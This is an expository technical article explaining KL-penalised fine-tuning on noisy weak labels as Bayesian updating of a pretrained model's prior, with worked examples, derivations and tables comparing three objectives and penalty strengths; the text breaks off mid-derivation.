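# KL-regularized fine-tuning on noisy labels as Bayesian updating of a pretrained prior

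## A pretrained model's beliefs and labels that are sometimes wrong

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model already contains a good deal of information about medicine, chess, law and other subjects the text covered. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the base model further on a much smaller set of examples for one task, usually questions paired with labels, which are the answers the model is meant to give. Labels come from paid annotators, experts or other models, and all of these make mistakes.

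A developer with unreliable labels therefore has two sources of information about each question, the base model's answer and the label. Ordinary fine-tuning treats the label as true and uses the base model only as a starting point. A common way to give the base model more weight is to add a penalty that grows as the fine-tuned model's answers move away from the base model's. This movement is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is multiplied by a coefficient, β, that sets the penalty's strength. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training a model for reward under this penalty amounts to Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Here, the evidence is a label with a known chance of being wrong.

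### What the base model contributes

A model's "beliefs" are just the probabilities it assigns. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measure these by giving a base model a multiple-choice question with four options and ending the prompt with "Answer:". They then record the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. These probabilities are p0(y|x), the probability of answer y to question x before any fine-tuning. They form the pretrained prior when treated as beliefs that precede the weak labels.

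Such numbers are useful as a prior only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability are correct, and likewise for every other probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models tend to be calibrated. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence was 70%, simply lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its prediction error. Pretraining works to reduce exactly that error, so it should already have removed such an easily corrected part of it. The paper fully proves one step of this argument and only partly proves the rest, but its experiments, on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, fit the prediction. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned at length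 before answering. Models were also not reliably calibrated after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

Instruction tuning does large damage to calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. On MMLU, a test with questions from 57 disciplines, the error was between 0.04 and 0.10 for six open-weight base models and between 0.11 and 0.42 for the instruction-tuned versions in their usual chat format. Accuracy improved even as calibration worsened. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% while calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.17. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly attributes the poor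 calibration to benchmarks, most of which score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer and so reward confident guessing. In the Bayesian reading, a more accurate model can therefore be a worse prior, and the base model is the natural candidate for p0.

A model can also be calibrated on average over a set of questions while being overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about history. Calibration doesn't imply knowledge either. If half of a set of yes-or-no questions have the answer yes, a model that gives 0.5 to both answers every time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities give no information about which answer is correct.

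### What the weak supervisor contributes

The other source is the weak supervisor, a less capable model (or person) that labels the training questions. The student is the more capable model that a developer fine-tunes on those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that people may one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. To study this problem now, they proposed an experiment in which a small model takes the human's place.

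The experiment has three steps. First the researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels and have it label a fresh set of questions; its answers are the weak labels. They then fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on clean labels, meaning labels known to be correct, to find out how well it can do with good supervision. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, puts the three results together:

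PGR = (student − supervisor) / (clean-label ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70%, and the model trained on clean labels 80%, the student has recovered 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 50%. The PGR is 0% if the student matches its supervisor, 100% if it matches the model trained on clean labels, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

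This formula does not include the base model's own accuracy. Suppose that in the same example the base model, given a well-written prompt and no fine-tuning, would have answered 72% of the questions correctly. The PGR is still 50% and the student still beats its supervisor, but fine-tuning on the weak labels has made the model worse. Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples came close to fine-tuning on many tasks, so this could happen in practice.

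Training on a weak label raises the probability that the student gives to that label, right or wrong. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, naive fitting should therefore end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. They hoped that a strong pretrained model would already represent the task well, so that the labels would only have to indicate which task is intended, and the student could outperform the supervisor by learning the task without the supervisor's mistakes. Whether the student learns those mistakes depends partly on when training stops. In some of their runs, the student's accuracy on clean test labels rose at first, then fell during the first pass through the training data as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors.

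Students usually outperformed their supervisors in those experiments, even without a KL penalty, and there are several possible explanations. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the student's greater capacity, stronger or differently structured regularisation (limits on how closely a model fits its data), and early stopping. It then examines whether a gain is possible without any of the three, when teacher and student both run plain linear regression over the same class of functions. A gain over the supervisor therefore does not by itself show that the student weighed its prior against the labels in a roughly Bayesian way. Showing that requires a separate argument, which starts from what the correct weighing would be.

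### Weighing one label against one belief

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The base model gives A a probability of 0.9, but the weak label is B. The noise rate ε, the probability that a weak label is wrong, is 0.2 whichever answer is correct. How confident should one be in A after seeing the label?

Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9:1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) states the rule in this form:

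posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive medical test, it is the rate of positives among people with the disease divided by the rate among people without it. The same calculation applies to a weak label. The supervisor errs with probability 0.2, so it gives the label B with probability 0.2 if A is correct and 0.8 if B is correct. The likelihood ratio for A is therefore 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. This lowers the odds of A from 9:1 to 2.25:1, and its probability from 0.9 to 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

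The contradicting label substantially lowers confidence in A, but A remains the more probable answer. Had the label been A, the same rule would have multiplied the odds by 4, to 36:1, and raised the probability to about 0.97. In log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, this multiplication becomes addition. The prior contributes ln 9, about 2.20, and the contradicting label subtracts ln 4, about 1.39, leaving 0.81. With two answers and this noise rate, a label always moves the log-odds by 1.39 in one direction or the other. A base model's preferred answer remains the more probable one after a single contradicting label if and only if its prior probability exceeds 0.8, the supervisor's reliability.

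The calculation also shows how bad calibration can lead to the wrong answer. If the model assigns A a probability of 0.9 but is right on only 75% of such questions, the prior odds should be 3:1. The label lowers them to 0.75:1, which gives A a probability of about 0.43. Someone who used 0.9 as the prior would keep A even though B is more likely.

### When the two sources share their mistakes

The calculation used a noise rate of 0.2 for every question, although the supervisor may err more often on questions that the base model also gets wrong. It assumed conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is known, the base model's belief gives no further information about the supervisor's weak label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states the general principle that the likelihoods of separate pieces of evidence multiply when the pieces are independent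 given the hypothesis. Without that independence, multiplying them counts some of the evidence twice.

To see how much overlapping errors matter, suppose a calibrated base model gives its preferred answer, A, a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 questions. A is then correct on 900 of them and the alternative, B, on the other 100. The supervisor mislabels 200 questions, a noise rate of 0.2. In the independent case, it mislabels a fifth of each group, or 180 and 20 questions. In the overlapping case, it mislabels 140 of the 900 questions that the base model gets right and 60 of the 100 that the base model gets wrong.

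| Supervisor's errors | Weak label | Questions where A is correct | Questions where B is correct | Probability of A given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A | 720 | 20 | 0.97 |
| Independent | B | 180 | 80 | 0.69 |
| Overlapping | A | 760 | 60 | 0.93 |
| Overlapping | B | 140 | 40 | 0.78 |

When the sources' errors overlap, a label carries less information. Agreement between the sources raises confidence less, because they tend to be wrong together, and disagreement lowers confidence less. The supervisor's overall accuracy is the same with or without the overlap, so a developer could not detect the overlap by measuring that accuracy.

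Some evidence suggests that language models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Its main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. This differs slightly from what matters in the table, because with only two answers, two models that are both wrong must agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures similarity beyond the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and finds that it rises with capability. A deliberately weak supervisor may therefore share fewer errors with its student. But Burns and colleagues drew both supervisor and student from one family of models, and they describe the weak labels' errors as depending on the question,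 which makes them harder to handle than uniform noise.

The pattern of errors also matters when there are several supervisors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of student, that knowing the size and overlap of the supervisors' errors still leaves a range of possible outcomes for the student. The outcome depends on the part of the error that the particular student can absorb.

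### How far the student has moved

Bayes' rule puts the belief in A at 0.69. Fine-tuning does not apply Bayes' rule, though. It adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a loss, and a KL penalty enters as one term of that loss. For a student that gives answer y the probability q(y), the divergence from the base model is

KL(q‖p0) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p0(y)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is the average, under the student's own probabilities, of the log-ratio between the student's probability and the base model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

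In the worked example, the base model assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and a student that has reached the Bayesian answer assigns about 0.692 and 0.308. The student's KL divergence from the base model is the sum of a term for A, 0.692 × ln(0.692/0.9) ≈ −0.182, and a term for B, 0.308 × ln(0.308/0.1) ≈ 0.346, which comes to about 0.16. A student that had fully adopted the weak label, with all its probability on B, would have a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30, which is fourteen times as large.

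The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(p0‖q) averages the log-ratio under the base model's probabilities instead, and for the Bayesian student it is 0.12. For the student with all its probability on B it is infinite, because that student assigns zero probability to an answer that has probability 0.9 under the base model. Papers and software call both directions a "KL penalty", but the two do not generally produce the same student.

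If β is zero, nothing in the loss keeps the student from fitting the label B. A very large β keeps the student near 0.9, so the label has almost no effect. The Bayesian answer of 0.69 lies between these extremes, and the β that produces it presumably depends on how noisy the labels are.

Anyone who trains a model this way still needs to know when combining the pretrained model's beliefs with the noisy labels works better than using either alone, and how strong the KL penalty should be.

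*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) studies estimators that use a parameter λ to weight the original training data against the weak labels. It finds that when both sources are biased, in general no value of λ makes the estimator converge to the truth, however much data there is. Averaging helps when errors cancel, but they don't cancel when both sources are biased in the same direction.

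A single penalty strength, β, may be too crude for the whole training set. *Trust Functions* (2026) argues for selecting the weak labels that deserve trust instead of treating them all equally, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses the need to find out whether the strong model already knows the answer. Both ideas are broadly consistent with Bayes' rule, under which the same label can overturn a weak belief but not a strong one. However, Korbak and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their Bayesian perspective offered limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters such as β, which developers set before training.

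## Writing an objective whose optimum is the posterior

On the disputed question, the base model gives A a probability of 0.9, the weak label is B and the noise rate is 0.2, so the posterior probability of A is 0.69. Training moves the student towards the probabilities that optimise its objective, the quantity the developer chose to maximise or minimise. Training a Bayesian student therefore requires an objective whose optimum is exactly the posterior.

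Three objectives combine a label with a KL penalty toward the base model:

- Objective A: maximise Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p0)
- Objective B: minimise −ln q(ỹ) + β KL(q‖p0)
- Objective C: minimise −ln q(ỹ) + β KL(p0‖q)

In Objective A, r(y) is the numerical reward for answer y, and the sum is the average reward of the student's answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat assistants on people's preferences, uses this form. In B and C, −ln q(ỹ) is the cross-entropy on the weak label ỹ, the loss that ordinary fine-tuning minimises. It is zero when the student gives the label probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

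The three produce quite different students, even though they look like minor variants of one idea. The derivations below assume that the model can set its probabilities for one question freely, which real models cannot do because they use the same parameters for every question.

### Maximising reward under the penalty

The student's probabilities have to sum to one, so Objective A is a maximisation under a constraint. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, solves it with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for such problems. Add λ(1 − Σ q(y)) to the objective, differentiate with respect to each q(y), and set the result to zero:

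r(y) − β (ln[q(y)/p0(y)] + 1) − λ = 0

Rearranging gives the log-ratio between the student and the base model:

ln[q(y)/p0(y)] = r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β

The last term is the same for every answer. After exponentiating both sides it becomes a common factor, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes its value:

q*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The best student's probabilities are the base model's, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to one. This optimum is unique because the objective is strictly concave in q. The result requires that β be above zero and that the student assign zero probability wherever the base model does.

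Nothing in this is Bayesian yet, since r could be any number at all. Now let the reward for answer y be ln P(ỹ|y), the log of the probability that the supervisor would give this label if y were correct, and set β to 1. The exponential undoes the logarithm, which leaves

q*(y) = p0(y) P(ỹ|y) / Σ p0(y′) P(ỹ|y′)

This is Bayes' rule. In the example, the reward is ln 0.2, or −1.61, for A and ln 0.8, or −0.22, for B. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for B. These sum to 0.26, so the posterior probability of A is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. The sum is the normalising constant Z, which is the probability, before anyone sees the label, that the supervisor will answer B.

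A second derivation is shorter and tells us more. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) proves the result by rewriting the divergence from the posterior in terms of the prior. In the present notation, the same rewriting turns Objective A into

β ln Z − β KL(q‖q*)

The first term doesn't depend on the student, so maximising Objective A is the same as minimising the student's divergence from the posterior. The formula also shows how far below the maximum any other student scores. In the example, the posterior scores ln 0.26, or −1.35. A student that stays at 0.9 despite the label scores −1.47, and one that moves all the way to the label scores −2.53.

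The solution depends on the reward r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling both doesn't change it. With the log-probability reward held fixed, a β other than 1 raises the likelihood to the power 1/β. At β = 2, the label counts for half as much on the log-odds scale, and the trained student gives A a probability of 0.82. At β = 0.5, the label counts double, and the probability is 0.36. Statisticians call the result a generalised posterior. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) describes such posteriors, in which the exponential of a negative loss replaces the likelihood, whether or not that exponential is a probability.

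*Deep Bootstrap for Bayesian Inference* (2022) traces the view of Bayes' rule as the solution to an optimisation problem back to 1975 work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan.

### Reading the reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues applied this reading to fine-tuning language models. They first considered training without a penalty, where a student that only maximises its average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. They call this distribution collapse. If the reward came from a weak label, such a student would answer B every time, whether the supervisor was right 99% of the time or 51%.

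To connect the penalised objective to Bayes' rule, they introduced a binary variable for whether a text is satisfactory and set the probability that it is to exp(r), where r is the text's reward. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the optimal fine-tuned model has the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Their proof sets β to 1 and requires that rewards are never positive, because exp(r) can't exceed 1 if it is a probability.

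A weak label fits this scheme better than most rewards do. Its log-probability is never positive, and the student conditions on an observed event, the supervisor's answer of B. But when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, exp(r/β) is usually not a measured probability, and Fan calls it a pseudo-likelihood. The term "Bayesian" therefore applies literally to labels with a known noise model, but is closer to an analogy for preference scores.

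Korbak and colleagues thought the main benefit of the Bayesian reading was that it separates modelling from inference. Modelling means choosing the distribution the student ought to have, and inference means getting the student, or some other procedure, to produce it. Suppose a trained student still gives A a probability of 0.88. The developer may have assumed too high a noise rate, which is a modelling error, or stopped training too early, which is an inference error. These errors are easy to tell apart for a question with two answers, because the developer can work out the target by hand.

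One can also do the inference without training, by drawing answers from the base model and keeping each with probability P(ỹ|y), which here means keeping a fifth of the As and four fifths of the Bs. Of 1,000 draws, about 180 As and 80 Bs are kept, so 69% of those kept are A. Korbak and colleagues class this kind of filtering with the sampling methods of Bayesian statistics. It works only on questions that have a label, whereas fine-tuning is meant to carry the information over to questions that don't.

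The Bayesian student outputs A 69% of the time, even though the question has one right answer. A user who wants a single answer can take A, the more probable one, and still know that it is far from certain. The objection that the student should give the right answer every time therefore seems to confuse belief with action. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for a single answer in tasks such as translation, but they note that a full distribution also measures the model's uncertainty.

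They acknowledged that the Bayesian interpretation gives limited guidance on hyperparameters. It also does not explain why average reward during training rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, a pattern other researchers had found in 2022. For weak labels, the lack of guidance on hyperparameters is less of a problem because the noise model fixes the scale of the reward, and therefore the appropriate β.

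### Cross-entropy with the same penalty

Developers who fine-tune on labels usually already have cross-entropy code, and adding a penalty to it gives Objective B. This objective doesn't include the noise rate, so the noise rate can influence the student only through the choice of β.

Write q for the student's probability of the labelled answer and p for the base model's. With two answers, Objective B is

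−ln q + β [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Its derivative is −1/q + β (logit q − logit p), where logit q is ln[q/(1 − q)], the log-odds of q. Setting this to zero gives

logit q = logit p + 1/(βq)

As in Bayes' rule, the student starts from the prior log-odds and adds a term for the label. Under Bayes' rule that term is a constant, ln[(1 − ε)/ε], or 1.39 in the example. Here it is 1/(βq), which depends on q, the probability the equation is solved for, and so the term is larger when the student ends up assigning the label a lower probability.

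The label term causes this. In Objective A, the rewards are fixed numbers, so raising the probability of answer B by 0.01 adds the same expected reward whether the student now gives B 0.1 or 0.9. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the label. A small increase in that probability reduces it nine times as much at 0.1 as at 0.9, so a label has the strongest effect when the student gives it the least probability.

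### Turning the penalty around

Objective C reverses the penalty. Without the parts that don't depend on q, it is

−ln q − β [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + βp)(1 − q) = β(1 − p)q, and solving for q gives

q = (1 + βp)/(1 + β)

This is a weighted average of the label, treated as a probability of 1 with weight 1/(1 + β), and the prior p, with weight β/(1 + β). If the base model gives the labelled answer zero probability, the student still gives it 1/(1 + β), whereas Bayes' rule would keep it at zero whatever the evidence.

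Speech researchers have used this form of penalty for over a decade. Yu, Yao and colleagues used a KL penalty to adapt a large recogniser to a small set of recordings while keeping it close to the original (*KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, 2013). Falavigna, Matassoni and colleagues restate the method as ordinary cross-entropy training on a blend of the label and the original model's prediction, which is the average just derived (*DNN Adaptation by Automatic Quality Estimation of ASR Hypotheses*, 2016).

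Their setting is close to weak supervision, since their labels were a recogniser's uncorrected transcripts of noisy recordings. They reasoned that the original model should get more weight where the transcript is worse, so they set the weight for each sentence from its predicted word error rate, with a floor to prevent overfitting. At best, they cut the recogniser's word error rate from 15.4% to 13.6%. But they credited most of the gain to discarding sentences whose transcripts were predicted to be poor, and found that varying the penalty weight had a limited effect. This is only a loose test of the Bayesian idea, because the error rates were predictions and the method averaged the transcript with the original model's output.

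### The three students compared

For a fair comparison, β in the table is set separately for each objective so that the student reaches 0.8 when the base model gives the labels equal probability, as it should with a supervisor that is right 80% of the time. The resulting β is 1 in Objective A, about 0.90 in B and 2/3 in C.

| Base model's probability for the labelled answer, p | Objective A (exact posterior) | Objective B | Objective C |
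|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no solution | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |

Where the base model already favours the label, the choice of objective hardly matters. The columns part when the label contradicts the base model, which is the case the penalty exists for. On the disputed question, in the row for p = 0.1, the Bayesian student still prefers A, student B is at a coin toss and student C has switched to the label. (Objective B has no solution at p = 0, because any probability on the label makes the penalty infinite and none at all makes the cross-entropy infinite.)

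The supervisor errs on one label in five regardless of p, but the error rate that would justify Objective B's update changes with p. At p = 0.1, Objective B multiplies the odds of the labelled answer by about 9, which would be correct if the supervisor erred on one label in ten. At p = 0.001, it multiplies them by about 250, which would be correct if the supervisor erred on about one label in 250.

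The damage can be large. If a calibrated base model gives its second choice a probability of 0.01 on each of 1,000 questions, that choice is correct on 10 of them. A supervisor with independent errors picks it on 8 of those 10 and, wrongly, on 198 of the other 990. On these 206 questions, Student C adopts the supervisor's label and is wrong on 198, while the Bayesian student keeps the base model's answer and is wrong on 8.

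Tuning β does not fix this, because the β at which Objective B or C matches the posterior depends on the strength of the prior belief. For Objective C, that β is 3.3 at p = 0.1 and 0.37 at p = 0.9. For Objective B, it is 2.3 at p = 0.1 and 0.74 at p = 0.9. Objective A matches the posterior for every strength of prior belief with β = 1.

### Multiplying beliefs and averaging them

The posterior is a product, so a very small factor from either source keeps the result small unless the other factor is very large. Objective C's optimum is an average, so one large term is enough to keep the result from being small. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, liken the product to a logical "and" and the average to a logical "or". *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a veto, which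 each source has under multiplication but not under averaging.

The direction of the KL divergence strongly affects which of the two results. KL(q‖p0) penalizes the student for putting probability where the base model has little, and KL(p0‖q) penalizes it for removing probability from answers the base model considers likely. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) calls the first direction "zero-forcing" and the second "zero-avoiding". Suppose there are two answers, and the base model gives one of them zero probability while the student gives it 0.6. KL(q‖p0) is then infinite, but KL(p0‖q) is only 0.92 nats, all of it because the other answer's probability fell from 1 to 0.4.

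Razafindralambo and colleagues recall the general rule for several sources. The distribution that minimises the average of KL(source‖q) is the ordinary mean of the sources, and the one that minimises the average of KL(q‖source) is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. Objective C follows the rule for ordinary means, because cross-entropy on a single label equals KL(label‖q), so both of its terms run from a source to the student. Objective B runs from the label to the student and from the student to the base model. It mixes the two directions, and its optimum is neither kind of mean. (Some methods also penalise a KL divergence between the student and the weak supervisor, which is a separate matter from the penalty toward the base model.)

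A geometric mean isn't a posterior either. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.9, and the label, also A, would on its own justify 0.8. The ordinary mean is 0.85 and the geometric mean is 0.86, so both lower confidence in A even though the label agrees with the base model. Multiplying the probabilities and renormalizing raises confidence to 0.97. Objective C avoids the drop only by treating the label as certainly correct.

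*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains when each rule is appropriate. Suppose several experts all give an event a probability of 0.9. If they base this on the same information, the group should also say 0.9. If each relies on separate private evidence, the group knows more than any one member and should go above 0.9. Geometric averaging therefore suits shared information, and multiplication suits private information. Ordinary averaging can be justified as a fair procedure, but not as a way of tracking the evidence. The paper also proves that multiplication is the only rule that gives the same result whether one expert learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards.

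A pretrained model and a weak supervisor probably fall between these cases. If both learned from much the same text, they share some information, which is another form of the problem of overlapping errors.

Objective C does turn out to be exact for one kind of supervisor. Imagine a supervisor that knows the correct answer with probability w and otherwise guesses, drawing its guess from the same probabilities as the base model. The probability of label ỹ is then w + (1 − w) p0(ỹ) if ỹ is correct and (1 − w) p0(ỹ) if it isn't. If the base model is calibrated, the overall probability of the label is p0(ỹ), and Bayes' rule gives the labelled answer a posterior of

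w + (1 − w) p0(ỹ)

This is Objective C's average, with w = 1/(1 + β). A surprising label from such a supervisor is strong evidence, because the supervisor would seldom have guessed it. If w = 0.6 and the base model gives A a probability of 0.9, the supervisor would label a true A as B only 4% of the time. A developer who uses Objective C in effect assumes errors of this sort, which depend on the base model's probabilities and so violate conditional independence.

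There is also a practical defence of Objective C, since base models are sometimes confidently wrong. Language models don't output exact zeros, so Objective A can eventually correct a wrong belief, but it may need several labels. At a noise rate of 0.2, an answer with a prior probability of 0.001 needs five independent labels in its favour to pass a posterior probability of one half. Objective C needs only one, but it also lets through many mistaken labels, so it seems better to fix an overconfident prior directly.

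### When the answer is a long text

When the output is a paragraph or a program, y stands for the whole text. The solution to Objective A keeps its form, but Z now sums over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can calculate the posterior by listing them.

The KL divergence also runs over whole texts. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the text is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same property to show that token-by-token cross-entropy adds up to a divergence over sequences. KL(q‖p0) averages over texts sampled from the student, and KL(p0‖q) over texts sampled from the base model. A penalty computed only on the supervisor's texts is easy to implement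 because they are already in the training data, but in general it equals neither divergence.

The evidence applies to the whole text, so it changes the probabilities of even those tokens that contain no answer. Suppose the base model begins its explanation in one of two ways, equally often. The first opening leads to answer A 98% of the time and the second 82% of the time, so the model answers A 90% of the time overall. The label is B. Its average likelihood is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.212 for texts with the first opening and 0.308 for texts with the second. The posterior therefore uses the first opening 41% of the time and the second 59%. A Bayesian student has to change how often it uses each opening based on the answers that opening tends to lead to, and it cannot learn this from a correction applied only to the final answer.

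The objectives also differ in how they treat wording. If the likelihood depends only on the answer a text reaches, the posterior rescales all texts with the same answer by the same factor, so the student keeps the base model's way of writing. Cross-entropy instead rewards only the supervisor's exact text, which might have a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the base model. If the student could set the probability of each text freely, then with the values of β from the table, Objective B would raise that probability to about 0.017 and Objective C to 0.60. The student would learn to reproduce the supervisor's text, including any errors.

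Finally, training only approximates the target. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) describes a "Rule of Three" under which exact Bayesian inference requires the right loss, the right divergence and freedom to choose any distribution. Objectives B and C use a different loss or divergence. A real network also lacks the freedom to choose any distribution, and Korbak and colleagues note that the posterior may lie outside the set that the model can represent. Maximising Objective A then finds the student in that set with the smallest KL(q‖q*), a method called variational inference. But many algorithms in use optimise substitutes for Objective A, and Fan states explicitly that they need not reach its optimum.

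The same target can be reached without reinforcement learning by drawing texts from the base model, weighting each by exp(r/β) and fitting the student to them with cross-entropy. Fan shows that this minimises KL(q*‖q), the reverse of the divergence in variational inference. In the example, 900 As with weight 0.2 and 100 Bs with weight 0.8 again give A a probability of 0.69. Both methods lead to the posterior if the student can represent it. Otherwise their results might differ, because minimising KL(q*‖q) pushes the student to cover everything that is plausible under the posterior, while minimising KL(q‖q*) allows it to concentrate on only part of that.

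The weighted method also depends on the base model producing the relevant answers. At p = 0.001, 1,000 draws contain the labelled answer once on average, and sometimes never. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 language models, methods that used equally fine-grained training signals made nearly identical updates when the base model's samples covered the target well, and different ones when they covered it badly.

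## Setting the penalty strength from a label-noise model

With the log-probability reward, Objective A gives the posterior at β = 1 whatever the noise rate. A simpler and more common reward is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. With that reward, as in Objectives B and C, the objective can account for the noise rate only through β. The formulas for β below are derived from an assumed noise model, not from experiments.

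### Two answers and one noise rate

The simplest model is symmetric noise, in which the supervisor errs with the same probability ε whichever answer is correct. With two possible answers, a label then shifts the log-odds of the labelled answer by

L = ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

Let p be the base model's probability for the labelled answer. After seeing the label, a Bayesian student puts the odds that this answer is correct at p(1 − ε) to (1 − p)ε, so it follows the label exactly when p is greater than ε.

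The β that reproduces this rule depends on the objective. In Objective A, the 0-or-1 reward multiplies the odds of the labelled answer by exp(1/β), which adds 1/β to the log-odds. Setting 1/β equal to L gives β = 1/L.

For Objective B, the optimum satisfies logit q = logit p + 1/(βq), where q is the student's probability for the labelled answer. The student should switch answers at p = ε, so q must equal 1/2 there. Since logit ε = −L, substituting these values gives 0 = −L + 2/β, so β = 2/L.

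Objective C has its optimum at q = (1 + βp)/(1 + β). Setting q = 1/2 and p = ε gives β = 1/(1 − 2ε).

| Noise rate ε | Shift L | β for Objective A | β for Objective B | β for Objective C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 1.44 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 4.93 | 5.00 |

All three values of β grow without limit as the noise rate ε approaches 0.5, where a label is no better than a coin toss. Raising ε from 0.40 to 0.45 roughly doubles β for Objective A, from 2.47 to 4.98. As ε approaches 0, β falls to 0 for Objectives A and B but only to 1 for Objective C.

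A value of β chosen for one objective can't be reused in another. Setting β = 1 is right for a supervisor that errs 27% of the time in Objective A, but 12% of the time in Objective B. In Objective C it is right only for a supervisor that never errs, because at β = 1 the student always gives the label at least half of its probability. Objective A depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so a reward of +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, which doubles the gap between them, requires β = 2/L.

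The values for B and C are higher than the 0.90 and 2/3 used in the earlier comparison of the three students, which also had a noise rate of 0.2. The earlier values gave the student the correct confidence when the base model was undecided. The new values make the student switch answers at the correct point, p = ε, and give the correct confidence only at that point. For a noise rate of 0.2, the students' probabilities for the labelled answer are as follows.

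| Base model's probability, p | Posterior and Objective A (β = 0.72) | Objective B (β = 1.44) | Objective C (β = 1.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Every student now gives the right answer the higher probability in every row, but the probabilities under B and C are too close to one half on both sides of the switch. This is harmless if a user only takes the more probable answer. But if the developer sends all answers below some confidence to an expert, under Objective C the expert would receive many questions that the evidence has already settled.

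The objectives can also differ again when a question has more than one label. If two independent labels agree, a Bayesian student at this noise rate follows them whenever p is above 0.059. Objective B has the same threshold if the losses for the two labels are summed. Objective C follows the two labels no matter how little probability the base model gave them.

### More than two answers

With K possible answers, symmetric noise means that the supervisor errs with probability ε and then picks each of the K − 1 wrong answers equally often. Any particular wrong label therefore has probability ε/(K − 1), and the shift in the labelled answer's favour, relative to any other answer, becomes

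L = ln[(1 − ε)(K − 1)/ε]

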